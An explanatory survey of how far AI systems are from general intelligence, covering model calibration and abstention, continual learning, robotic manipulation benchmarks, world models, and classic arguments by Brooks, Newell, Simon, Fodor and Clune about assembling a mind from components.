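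OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) found a calibration error of 0.7 points on a set of exam questions after pretraining, and 7.4 points after the training that made the model a helpful assistant. So the pretrained network had good information about its own uncertainty, and later training damaged the connection between that information and its answers. This is encouraging for step 3 of the argument, because repairing a connection is usually easier than inventing a missing ability.

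Declining to answer can greatly reduce a model's error rate. In 2025 OpenAI compared two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. A small version of GPT-5 got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. A ranking by accuracy alone would have put o4-mini first.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, also found in November 2025 that the model with the most correct answers can still rarely decline when it doesn't know. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered about 53% of the company's 6,000 test questions correctly, more than any other model tested. When it did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one 88% of the time instead of declining, so it answered about 41% of all questions incorrectly. A smaller Claude model gave a wrong answer in less than 30% of the cases where it did not have the right one. Developers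 have released several generations of models since, and both tests put deliberately difficult questions to models without a search engine, so the figures are weak evidence about everyday use.

### What Hassabis and Patel expect

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that AI systems were "nowhere near" AGI. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reports that Hassabis thought "one or two more breakthroughs" might be needed and gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within the decade. The gaps he listed were learning from a few examples, continual learning, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. Models have since become much better at reasoning about problems with checkable answers. The experiments of 2026 show progress on the first three gaps but do not close any of them.

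Opinion was already divided about how long that would take. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever agreed with Patel that the problem was important, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was more optimistic. In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any office job as easily as a person does. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) also argued against very short forecasts. He argued that companies were spending heavily to train models on one skill after another, such as using a web browser or a spreadsheet, which would make little sense if a system that could learn like a person were close.

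On 13 November, Patel (2026) announced a much shorter forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The main reason is how quickly models improved at mathematics. Patel thinks AI research resembles the parts of mathematics that models do best, because researchers can try many combinations of known ideas and measure which work. On this view, automated researchers would then find the missing method of learning.

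So Patel changed the forecast without concluding that models could now learn on the job. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still says that GPT-6 "can't be my video editor" and that models remain worse than people at almost everything in the economy. One of the writers of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress, had made nearly the same argument in a reply to Patel's June 2025 essay, saying that an advance that seems due in 2032 could arrive years earlier if machines do the research.

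Critics object that the hard part of research is deciding what to measure. Patel answers that some good measures already exist, including how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen. That is a reasonable answer for data efficiency, which a program can score in minutes. It works less well for learning a job such as editing over six months, because each trial takes that long and the manager may not be able to explain why one editor is better than another. Automated researchers could still make progress with shorter tests, but they would have to find out whether success on these carries over to the real job.

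## Perception, movement and physical skill

Small children can cross a cluttered room and pick up a toy years before they can do long division, but machines acquired these abilities in the opposite order. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could match adults at draughts and on some intelligence tests, while no machine had the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox, and *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) still counts it as a weakness of AI. If the paradox holds, exams and puzzles make step 3 of the argument look easier than it is, because they mostly test skills that people find hard.

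Moravec attributed this to evolution. Animals have had to see, move and find food for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has given them large, efficient brain systems for these tasks. Abstract thought is perhaps a hundred thousand years old, so people do it slowly and with effort. Seeing feels easy because nearly all the work happens outside awareness, so people underestimate how much work it takes.

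This is a better explanation of why grasping is easy for people than of why it is hard for machines. Which tasks are hard for a neural network depends largely on its training data, and Abel (2026) observes in *Google DeepMind presenta Gemini Robotics 2.5* that the internet has far more text than recordings of hands gripping screws. Recognising objects is also an ancient ability, yet networks became good at it in the 2010s, once researchers had collected millions of labelled photographs. If missing data is the main problem, robots should improve quickly when developers find a substitute for it.

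### How a model sees and moves

A language model works on lists of numbers, one list for each token, so developers convert images into the same form. A common method cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 squares, each 16 pixels wide. Each square contains 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels × 3 colours), and a table of weights turns them into a list like the one for a text token. The model also receives each square's position in the picture. It then learns to connect pictures with text by training on the two together.

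A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands. Google's RT-2, introduced in 2023, divided each kind of movement, such as moving the hand forward or turning the wrist, into 256 possible sizes. A command was then a short string of whole numbers, which the model predicted the same way it predicted the next word of a sentence. Some newer VLAs produce a short stretch of smooth movement all at once.

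Many humanoid robots use two models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026). One plans the task, and the other, a vision-language-action (VLA) model, turns the plan into low-level commands.

Since 2026, general language models have also controlled robots directly. In Leet, Menon and colleagues' *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026), a model outputs seven numbers for each robot arm: three for the position of the gripper, three for its orientation and one for how far it opens. Ordinary software calculates the joint angles from these numbers. The model then receives new camera images and outputs the next position.

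OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is too slow to control a walking robot in real time. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the robotics company Galbot had the model control a simulated one. Thirty seconds of walking took 250 calls to the model, averaging about 40 seconds each, or almost three hours in total. The simulator paused during each call, but a real robot would have fallen over. The delay is one reason to leave balance and fine movement to a smaller, faster controller.

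### Car parts in a factory

Google DeepMind announced its newest VLA, Gemini Robotics 2.5, in November 2026 (Parada 2026). The company tried it on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, using Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2. According to Abel, the robot took metal parts out of randomly filled bins and arranged them in trays in the order that the cars on the line needed them. A planning model tracked the work while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, and together they succeeded 96% of the time.

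According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, this was a proof of concept, and DeepMind did not publish the number of attempts, how long they took or the line speed. Abel notes that a human worker makes almost no mistakes at this job. If the 96% applied to each part and a car needed ten parts, about a third of the cars would have at least one error.

The factory also removes much of what makes physical work difficult, because the parts, bins and trays are the same every day. Skill was uneven across DeepMind's wider tests of more than 200 tasks. The Chinese outlet 智东西 reports some of the results in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). Compared with an earlier model, the success rate rose from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% for moving a hanging mug to a table, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

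Small differences between tasks can greatly change how often a robot succeeds. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the previous version of Gemini Robotics unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time. Screwing it in requires lining up the threads first, and a slight error in the angle makes them jam.

DeepMind also used simulation to make up for some of the missing data. According to Abel, DeepMind's general model, Gemini 4 Argon, generated thousands of simulated trials and digital copies of workplaces so the robot could practise before entering the factory.

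### A humanoid in a simulator

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested general language models on ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The model had five practice attempts at each task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. The testers then gave it ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

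GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra made no mistakes when playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. But in 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack and no laundry ended up in the washing machine. The contrast between addition and laundry fits the pattern Moravec described. Walking is an exception, since it is also an ancient skill, yet every model walked the robot to its goal every time.

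Some things are easier in a simulator than in reality, because cameras stay exactly where they should be, robot arms do not sag, and nothing breaks. Leet and colleagues mention an earlier study in which researchers tested GPT-6 Astra on real arms and stopped after 33 trials because its commands repeatedly caused unsafe movements that damaged the hardware.

### Real robot arms

Leet and colleagues gave nine language models six tasks on a real two-armed robot, including stacking bowls, putting a cap on a pen and packing objects into a safe. Each model made 20 attempts at every task, with at most 40 actions per attempt, and got partial credit for completing steps. The best models had average scores of 45% to 48%, mostly from partial credit on attempts they didn't finish.

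Scores on this test doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. That rate cannot continue for long on the same test, because a score of 48% can double only once. But other tests also show fast progress. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), another Chinese report, describes a test of 16 tasks on real two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts.

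Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many such tests into an index, in which two general language models now rank above every system built specifically for robots. Playground sells evaluations, so it has some interest in exciting results, but it also reports the models' limits. On the hardest tasks in one test with real robots, the best language model fully finished one in ten. Each success took about 30 minutes and cost about $115.

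The index also bears on how separate the components are. Across 21 language models, skill at controlling robots closely follows skill at programming, with a rank correlation of 0.81, which makes sense because the models control robots partly by writing code. But the newest top models are much better with robots than their programming scores predict. Playground suspects that developers have started to train them specially for this, though its data cannot confirm it. If that is right, some physical skill came from general training and the rest required specialized training.

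### What still goes wrong

A sense of touch would have helped with the bowls. They were too wide for the gripper, so the robot had to pinch the thin rim. A person would have felt the rim, but the robot's sensor gave nearly the same reading for a rim as for empty air, and the weaker models often let go of bowls they were holding securely. The five stronger models lifted the bowl and looked, and each completed the task in at least 70% of attempts, compared with at most 25% for each of the four weaker ones.

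Standing the bottles upright required spatial reasoning. The bottles were so far away that the arms had to stretch almost fully to reach them, which left few grips. A good solution was to drag the bottles closer first. The models stood one bottle upright in six of 180 attempts and never stood up two in the same attempt.

The most extensive study so far, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), covers 12 benchmarks and eight real robot set-ups. Before each task, GPT-6 Astra could study recorded demonstrations and prepare notes, pictures and code for itself. This material raised its success rate on one humanoid benchmark from 70.8% to 90.8%, but helped much less when the test differed from the demonstrations. Without demonstrations, the model had trouble figuring out how unfamiliar objects and mechanisms work.

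Allowing ten times the usual number of steps on a difficult simulated benchmark also roughly tripled the success rate, to 81.9%, because the model detected its failures and tried again. Real robots have fewer chances to retry. In Leet and colleagues' experiments, models squeezed a pen cap so that it shot out of reach, or bumped the safe shut before they had filled it.

Long household jobs were among the hardest tasks in the 12 benchmarks. The model focused on the current step and lost track of other things it had changed, such as a refrigerator it had left open. It also reasoned so slowly that its view of the room could be out of date by the time it moved.

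An ordinary home combines all these difficulties. The objects are unfamiliar, many of them are soft, the work takes many steps, and children and pets keep moving while the robot computes its next action. Success in a factory or a simulator is therefore weak evidence that a robot will work in a home. But none of the failures looks like a fundamental barrier. Better touch sensors, faster models and more practice would address most of them, and stronger models already handle the bowls much better than weaker ones.

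### Tests of sight and everyday physics

A robot can drop a cup because it misjudged where the cup was, because it failed to predict that the cup would slip, or because its gripper was clumsy. Tests without a robot help separate these causes.

In 2024 Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues tested four leading models on very basic vision, with questions such as whether two circles overlap or how many times two lines cross. The models averaged under 60% on questions that almost any person can answer at a glance. Models' spatial reasoning has improved a lot since. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes GPT-6 Astra making a detailed 3D model of a car's transmission and, after five tries, painting a good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm and some brushes.

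Robots also have to judge timing, for instance when to stop pouring coffee. In Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, a planning model had to find the right moment in videos. It was accurate 91.3% of the time and missed by an average of 0.96 seconds. That is good enough for deciding when to start the next job, but pouring for an extra second could make a nearly full cup overflow.

Tests of intuitive physics use a method from research on infants, who look longer at events that should be impossible. A system watches a pair of videos and has to identify the impossible one. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen in both videos, but comes out in one and vanishes in the other. On IntPhys 2, which Meta released in 2025, people were nearly always right, while most systems did little better than guessing.

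Another 2025 test, Physics-IQ, showed video generators the start of a real event, such as a falling row of dominoes, and compared their continuation with what happened. A score of 100 meant that the video matched reality as closely as two recordings of the same event match each other. The best system scored about 30. OpenAI's Sora made the most realistic-looking videos but scored only 10, so realistic video is poor evidence that a system has learned any physics. Newer systems have replaced all of these, and the scores are mainly useful for showing how different making realistic video is from predicting physical events.

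### LeCun's case for a world model

Yann LeCun won a Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on neural networks, and left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs. He argues that language models will never reach humanlike intelligence. At Davos in January 2026, Kahn reports, he said they succeeded because "language is easy". Language models can pass the bar exam, but there are still no household robots and no cars that can drive themselves everywhere.

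LeCun thinks the missing part is a world model, which predicts what will happen next and what each possible action would cause. People plan by imagining what different actions would lead to and choosing the action with the best result. He argues that a system that cannot do this cannot act sensibly in a world it has not seen before. He thinks a system must learn its world model from video and other records of the real world, because text leaves out most of what happens there.

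#### Predicting summaries instead of pixels

Nobody can predict every pixel of a video. If a car drives past a tree, its path is predictable but the movement of each leaf is not, and a network that has to predict both wastes effort on the leaves. LeCun's design, the joint embedding predictive architecture or JEPA, predicts a summary of the scene instead. Training hides part of a video and reduces the error

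| P(E(x)) − E(y) |

Here x is the visible part and y the hidden part. The encoder E turns each into a list of numbers, and the predictor P predicts the second list from the first. The encoder can leave out the leaves, since including them would only make the error larger. But it could also make the error zero by giving every video the same list, which would carry no information about the video. One way to prevent this is to produce E(y) with a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which training does not adjust directly.

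A robot can plan with such a model if P also takes actions into account. Given a picture of the goal, the robot tries out many sequences of actions in the model, finds the one whose predicted summary is closest to the summary of the goal, does the first action, and plans again.

Meta tested this in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, which LeCun helped to develop. The model learned from over a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. In laboratories absent from its training data, it controlled an arm that picked up objects and put them in the right place in 65% to 80% of attempts. That is impressive for so little robot data, but the tasks were short, and longer ones required people to supply pictures of the intermediate steps.

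An earlier V-JEPA model also picked out the impossible video 98% of the time on the first version of IntPhys, where systems that predicted pixels scored close to chance. This is good evidence for predicting summaries rather than pixels. It is weaker evidence about language models in general, since the comparison used models from early 2025.

#### Do language models already have world models?

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues looked for a model of the board inside a small network trained on lists of moves from the game Othello. They had trained the network only to predict the next move, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal numbers. When they changed those numbers to represent a different position, the network usually predicted moves that were legal in the new position. So the network had built a model of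 the board and was using it to predict moves.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues reported a less encouraging result in 2024. They trained a network on taxi journeys in New York, and it gave nearly perfect directions. But the street map implied by its answers contained impossible roads, some running over other streets. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, the network's accuracy fell to 67%. A system can therefore predict well in familiar conditions even though its world model is partly wrong, and the faults appear when conditions change.

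Video models have also learned something about the world. In 2025, Google researchers found that Veo 3, a video generator, could solve small mazes by making a video of a path through them, although nobody had trained it to do that. Its results on physical events were much less reliable.

The robot results of late 2026 are the most serious evidence against LeCun. General language models now beat specialised robot systems on Playground's index, and they recover from mistakes by predicting what a different action would do. LeCun can answer that these models now learn from images as well as text, and perhaps from robot data, which is close to what he said was necessary. He can also point to the empty washing machines. The claim that this family of models will never handle the physical world looks increasingly doubtful, but text alone may well not be enough.

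LeCun objects to a particular method. He expects machines to reach humanlike intelligence once they have good world models, so he sees the obstacle as an unsolved problem rather than a fundamental limit.

### Does general intelligence need a body?

Hendrycks and colleagues leave motor skill out of their definition of AGI, while Burnell and colleagues include it. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any of their ten faculties to fail at some things most people can do.

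The dispute predates both definitions. Rodney Brooks argued around 1990 that AI research should start with mobile robots, because intelligence develops through dealing with the real world. Oren Etzioni replied in *Intelligence without Robots* that software can be a real world too. An operating system or a database changes while a program is working, and the program never has access to all of it at once. Etzioni's team built a "softbot", a software robot that carried out tasks in Unix and had to plan with incomplete information and mix planning with acting. Such experiments were also much cheaper than building robots. Today's agents, which work through web browsers and code, descend from this idea, and they became useful well before household robots did.

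*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* takes a similar position. Words have to connect to something beyond other words, but images, sounds and software can provide the connection, and a system might even learn physical intuition without a body. Children with severe muscle diseases offer some support for this, because they can have ordinary intelligence even though they may never walk or lift a cup. But they can see, hear and feel, so their example shows only that strong, skilful movement is unnecessary.

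A machine without any physical skill could therefore have general intelligence in most senses, but it would not be fully humanlike, since nearly everyone can learn to handle objects to some extent. To test a model's control fairly, researchers can compare it with a person operating the same robot remotely, using the same cameras and grippers. If the person can load a washing machine and the model cannot, the model lacks a skill, but if neither can, the robot needs better grippers.

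## Why working components may not add up to a working mind

In Minsky's example of the falling tower, Find and Grasp both work, but the tower still falls. Step 4 of the argument, assembly, could fail in the same way. A machine might pass a test of every component and still do badly at whole tasks, because the components are the wrong ones or interfere with each other, or because some thinking cannot be divided into components. Most of these worries have good replies, but several of the replies require giving up the picture of the mind as built from blocks.

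### Brooks and the steel seats

In *Intelligence Without Representation*, written in 1987, Brooks (1991) argued that human-level intelligence was too complex and too poorly understood for anyone to divide it into the right pieces yet. He added that even researchers who had the right pieces would not know what information each piece should pass to the others, or in what form.

Brooks imagined engineers from the 1890s who travel through time and spend a few hours in the cabin of a Boeing 747. Back home they try to copy it, dividing the work among specialists who rarely talk to each other. The seat group uses solid steel. Someone suggests hollow tubes to save weight, but the others reason that the 747 flies despite being so heavy, so weight cannot be a problem. The seats would pass any test done on them alone, and the fault appears only when someone tries to fly the aircraft, because nobody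 knew that the groups had to agree on weight.

Brooks divided his own robots by activity. The first layer makes a robot avoid obstacles, the second makes it wander, and the third makes it head for distant places. Each layer connects sensors to motors, and engineers get it working before they add the next, so they have a complete robot at every stage. The layers need few interfaces because they affect each other mostly through the world. Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory that collected drink cans, closed its hand whenever something interrupted a beam of infrared light between its fingers. The hand needed no signal from the arm that it had found a can, so a person could also put one in the robot's hand.

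In reply to this approach, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1991) agreed in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning. But he argued that a creature without concepts can do only so much, because some kinds of perception, learning and control require concepts or are much easier with them. Herbert could use a beam of light to react to a can in front of it, but the beam could not help it work out who had left the can there. Kirsh seems to have been right. Robots built in layers, including some vacuum cleaners, got good at moving around, but nobody extended the method to language or mathematics.

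Brooks's criticism of how others divided intelligence does not depend on whether his own division succeeded. But he claimed only that nobody at the time could divide it correctly. That is an unsolved problem, not a fundamental barrier. The problem of interfaces has also become easier. A planning model can give a movement model instructions in ordinary words because both have learned from text, so nobody had to design that interface. Words are less useful for some information, such as how hard to squeeze a paper cup.

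### Newell's warning to psychologists

Psychologists had run into a similar problem when they tried to combine their findings. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1972), Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, commented on a symposium of experimental work that he greatly admired. He thought that every paper made a contribution, but he could not put them together, and he did not see how the psychologists could either.

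In a few minutes, Newell had listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying, such as people's ability to see at a glance how many dots are on a card if there are only a few. He also listed 24 either-or questions, such as whether people search their memory one item at a time or all at once. He compared this style of research to the game of twenty questions. He expected thirty more years of it to produce about a hundred new phenomena and forty new questions, but no theory of how people think. One dispute, about how people report what they hear when each ear receives different sounds, was still unresolved after 18 years and hundreds of papers.

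Part of Newell's diagnosis applies to AI benchmarks. People can do the same task by different methods, so he told psychologists to find out which method a person is using and never to average over several. Suppose each person in an experiment learns a word suddenly, some on the second try and others on the fifth. The average score rises smoothly, although nobody learned gradually. Similarly, a model's score of 60% on a planning test could combine problems it solved by planning with problems it recognised from training, and only the planning is likely to carry over to an unfamiliar task.

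Newell also set a high standard for explanations. William Chase and Herbert Simon had shown that chess masters see positions as familiar patterns of pieces. Newell replied that this did not yet explain why masters play better, and that someone would have to build a program that saw positions this way and check how well it played. According to Mind Hacks' *You can’t play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015), the remedy he pursued most was a single program for all mental tasks. He worked on one, called Soar, until his death in 1992, and its designers later helped write the Common Model of Cognition.

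Newell's warning is less serious for engineers than for psychologists, because he wanted a theory of the whole mind, while step 4 requires only a working machine. Developers of language models had no theory of how grammar, knowledge and reasoning fit together. They trained one network on all three, which was closer to Newell's remedy than to solving each problem separately.

### The two watchmakers

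*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) gives the best-known argument for building complex things from parts. It describes two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. The telephone often interrupts them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora makes groups of ten parts that stay together, joins ten of these into a larger group, and makes a watch from ten of the larger groups. When he is interrupted, he loses only the group he is working on.

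Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part. To finish a run of n parts, he has to complete n − 1 parts and then add one more, which succeeds 99% of the time. If it fails, he starts the run again. The average number of steps, Sₙ, is therefore

Sₙ = (Sₙ₋₁ + 1) / 0.99

Since a run of no parts takes no steps, this works out as

Sₙ = (0.99⁻ⁿ − 1) / 0.01

| | Parts in a run | Average steps per run | Runs per watch | Average steps per watch |
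|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempus | 1,000 | 2,316,257 | 1 | 2,316,257 |
| Hora | 10 | 10.57 | 111 | 1,174 |

Hora needs 111 runs because he makes 100 small groups, 10 larger ones and the watch itself. Tempus takes almost 2,000 times as long.

Simon's own estimate was about 4,000 times. Saltzer (1996) corrects the calculation and traces the mistake in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, a set of MIT teaching notes. Simon multiplied the number of attempts each man needs by the number of parts he loses in an interruption, about 100 for Tempus and 5 for Hora. But nine out of ten of Hora's attempts succeed, and a successful attempt takes ten steps, so his average attempt takes almost ten steps instead of five. This is why Simon's estimate is about twice the corrected one.

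The mistake does not affect Simon's point that stable intermediate stages make complex things far easier to produce. His second example is a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Someone trying combinations blindly would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks when turned to its correct setting, the average falls to about 500.

A benchmark for one ability is supposed to let engineers finish that part and move on to the next. This is the strongest reason to treat the mind as a set of separate parts. But it works only if the best design for one part does not depend on the others. If the best form of memory depends on how the system reasons, a memory module can get full marks on its own and still be wrong for the finished machine. Brooks's engineers made this kind of mistake when they judged their steel seats finished. Saltzer also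 points out that the correct way to divide a system can be very hard to find among thousands of plausible but wrong ones.

### Rooms with thick walls

Simon also described systems that can be divided, which he called nearly decomposable. The parts of such a system affect each other much less than the things inside each part affect one another. His example is a building with well-insulated walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. He sets the rate of heat flow at 100 between neighbouring cubicles in the same room and at only 1 or 2 between rooms. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room reaches a uniform temperature within hours, while the whole building takes days.

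Over a short time, therefore, each room's temperature is almost independent of the others. Over a longer time the other rooms matter, but only through their average temperatures. Predicting the temperature of one room would require one thermometer in each of the others instead of one in every cubicle. If the mind is nearly decomposable, engineers can build a component while knowing only a little about the rest.

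There are reasons to think that the mind is partly made of separate parts. People with amnesia can still learn new skills, for instance. Simon's parable of the watchmakers also suggests that evolution would favour brains with stable parts, since complex designs without them would take too long to evolve. But the mind's parts may not match the abilities that people have names for. The Common Model, for example, has a separate part for working memory but not for reasoning.

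Simon mentioned an exception that may also apply to the mind. Most industries in an economy depend strongly on only a few others, but consumers affect nearly all of them. If process overlap theory is right, the control of attention similarly affects most kinds of thinking, so engineers could develop sight and hearing fairly separately from each other but not from attention.

The philosopher Paul Cilliers, who wrote the introduction to a reprint of Simon's *The architecture of complexity*, thought Simon "a little optimistic" about the connections that cut across a system's main divisions. Simon hoped these connections would usually be minor. Cilliers replied that they are nonlinear, meaning their effects are not proportional to their causes, so nobody can predict in general what they will do. He suggested that complex systems may be decomposable and non-decomposable at the same time.

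Simon thought that the parts and the laws governing them determine what the whole does, but that working out the whole's behavior from them is far from trivial. If he is right, assembling the parts can be extremely hard even if nothing fundamental prevents it.

### Fodor on thinking that draws on everything

Fodor, in *Modularity of mind* (1983), accepted that some of the mind consists of separate parts, which he called modules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* lists nine features of a module, including speed and automatic operation. The important one for assembling a mind from parts is informational encapsulation, which means that a module cannot use most of what the person knows. In a well-known illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. People who have measured the lines still see them as unequal, because the visual system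 does not use their knowledge that the lines are equal.

Fodor thought that perception works this way but that deciding what to believe does not. Suppose a woman notices at noon that her neighbour's curtains are still closed. Whether she should worry depends on whether he works nights, whether he mentioned a holiday, and whether she heard his radio an hour ago. Nothing marks these facts in advance as relevant to curtains, and almost any other belief could turn out to matter. A module for interpreting curtains would not have access to the belief about the radio, and if it had access to every belief, it would no longer be a module. Dietrich and Fields therefore describe the mind, as Fodor conceived it, as encapsulated modules plus a central processor that is not encapsulated.

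#### The frame problem

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem in 1969 while trying to describe actions in formal logic. If a robot paints a box red, the box stays where it was and the door stays shut, but a program that reasons by logic cannot assume this unless its rules include it. With 100 possible actions and 1,000 facts, a programmer might have to write nearly 100,000 rules about what does not change. Logicians later found compact ways to state that things stay the same unless something changes them.

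Fodor used the name for the broader problem of how a mind finds the beliefs that matter without going through all of them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a bomb in it. The robot pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. When the bomb explodes, this robot is still proving that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it runs out of time while listing thousands of things to ignore.

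In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), Fodor used this to raise a doubt about computation. A classical program handles each symbol according to its form, which is the same wherever the symbol appears. But the importance of a thought depends on the other thoughts that accompany it. In Fodor's example, the news that there will be no wind tomorrow ruins a plan to sail to Chicago but makes no difference to a plan to drive there. In *What Computations (Still, Still) Can't Do*, Wilson describes this as a tension between the local nature of computation and the global nature of thought.

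Some psychologists hold that the whole mind consists of modules, and Clarke's *The Mind Almost Works That Way* defends a version of that view against Fodor. Fodor objects that if one module handles promises and another handles physical danger, something has to decide which of them should deal with a given situation. To decide well, it must already understand the situation, so it needs access to more information than either module has. Connecting separate parts can therefore require an ability that the parts lack.

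#### The replies to Fodor

One reply is that Fodor set the standard too high. He took scientific reasoning as a model of how people form beliefs, but science is the work of many people over many years. *On Fodor's Problem* points out that a person thinks privately, often without outside help, and within seconds or minutes, so there is no reason to expect one mind to do what science does. Dietrich and Fields also argue that Fodor's thesis is committed to ideal rationality. The woman with the worrying neighbour may remember his holiday only after she has called the police, and a machine could make the same mistake and still be humanlike.

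In *So How Does the Mind Work?*, Steven Pinker objected that Fodor had argued against the wrong kind of computer. Pinker had argued that the mind is a computational system, but not that it is built like a Turing machine, which handles one symbol at a time. A network in which many units influence each other at once might respond to context much more easily.

### Does attention answer Fodor?

Large language models now provide a way to test Pinker's reply. Most of them use a mechanism called attention, which lets every token draw on the tokens before it. For each token, the network calculates a list of numbers called a query, which represents what kind of information would be useful. It also calculates a key for each earlier token, which represents what that token has to offer. Multiplying the query and key number by number and adding up the results gives a score s, and the share of attention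 that token i receives is

exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

If three earlier tokens get scores of 4, 1 and 0, their shares are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The network mixes information from the three in these proportions, and repeats this in dozens of layers. Training adjusts the weights that produce the queries and keys, so nobody writes rules about what is relevant.

*Yes, it does*, another reply to Fodor, separates his worry about global properties from the problem of finding what is relevant. The attention mechanism in neural networks is a good answer to the worry about global properties. Each step is simple arithmetic on a few lists of numbers, yet the result for each token depends on everything before it. For example, a sentence about the lack of wind produces different numbers if it follows a plan to sail than if it follows a plan to drive. A computation can therefore depend on context even though each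 of its steps is local. This also counts against the view of Jaeger and colleagues that algorithms have no context in which anything could be relevant.

Attention solves the second problem only in part. It covers only what is in the context, and a fact stored in the weights helps only if something in the context triggers its recall. Comparing everything also takes a lot of computation. A context of a million tokens contains about 500 billion pairs, and a network with ordinary attention compares all of them in every layer, although newer designs avoid comparing them all.

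Models also miss things in long contexts. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* includes results from a test with eight similar items hidden in a text of about 128,000 tokens. Four leading models from 2025 scored between 47% and 77%. Newer models are probably better, but such tests are easier than Fodor's problem because the question tells the model what to look for. Without such a hint, GPT-4o often failed to use what it had worked out about the people in the *SimpleToM* stories.

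Fodor may therefore have been right that separate modules cannot judge relevance, but wrong to conclude that computation cannot do it either. Attention works because it draws on the whole context instead of dividing it among separate modules. If judging relevance requires this kind of access, engineers can still build a machine that does it, but probably not by connecting finished modules that share little information.

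### Clune's two phases

The computer scientist Jeff Clune asked how engineers would connect the pieces in practice. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, describes most AI research as following an unstated plan with two phases. In the first, where nearly everyone was working, researchers discover the pieces that intelligence might need. In the second, somebody puts them all together. Clune's partial list of pieces has dozens of entries, from ways of setting a network's starting weights to planning and theory of mind.

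Clune gives three reasons why the second would be extraordinarily difficult:

1. There are very many ways to combine the pieces.
2. The pieces interact, so a version that works well with some pieces may work badly with others.
3. It is hard to find the fault in a machine made of dozens or hundreds of complicated parts, many of which nobody can see inside.

Together, the first two reasons undo the advantage of Simon's clicking safe. Suppose there are 40 pieces and three versions of each. If the pieces did not affect each other, engineers could find the best versions with 120 tests. If every piece affected every other, they might have to test 3⁴⁰ combinations, or about 12 billion billion. Real systems are somewhere in between. The most ambitious efforts that Clune knew of had combined about six to thirteen pieces, and even then researchers could not establish how much each piece contributed.

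Interactions can even make an improvement harmful. A robot's arm might learn to correct for camera software that always places objects two centimetres too far to the left. If engineers then installed perfect camera software, the arm would start to miss. Both components would pass their own tests, but the robot would work worse than before.

Clune adds a social difficulty. Science mostly rewards small teams that publish a few papers a year, but assembling the components might take one very large team many years, like the Apollo programme.

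#### Learning the whole instead

Clune's alternative is an algorithm that produces general AI by learning as much as possible automatically. It would search for a network design, learn its own learning method, and invent its own training environments. Clune thought the last task was the hardest and least studied, and cited evolution as proof that some process of this kind can work, though evolution required an enormous amount of computation.

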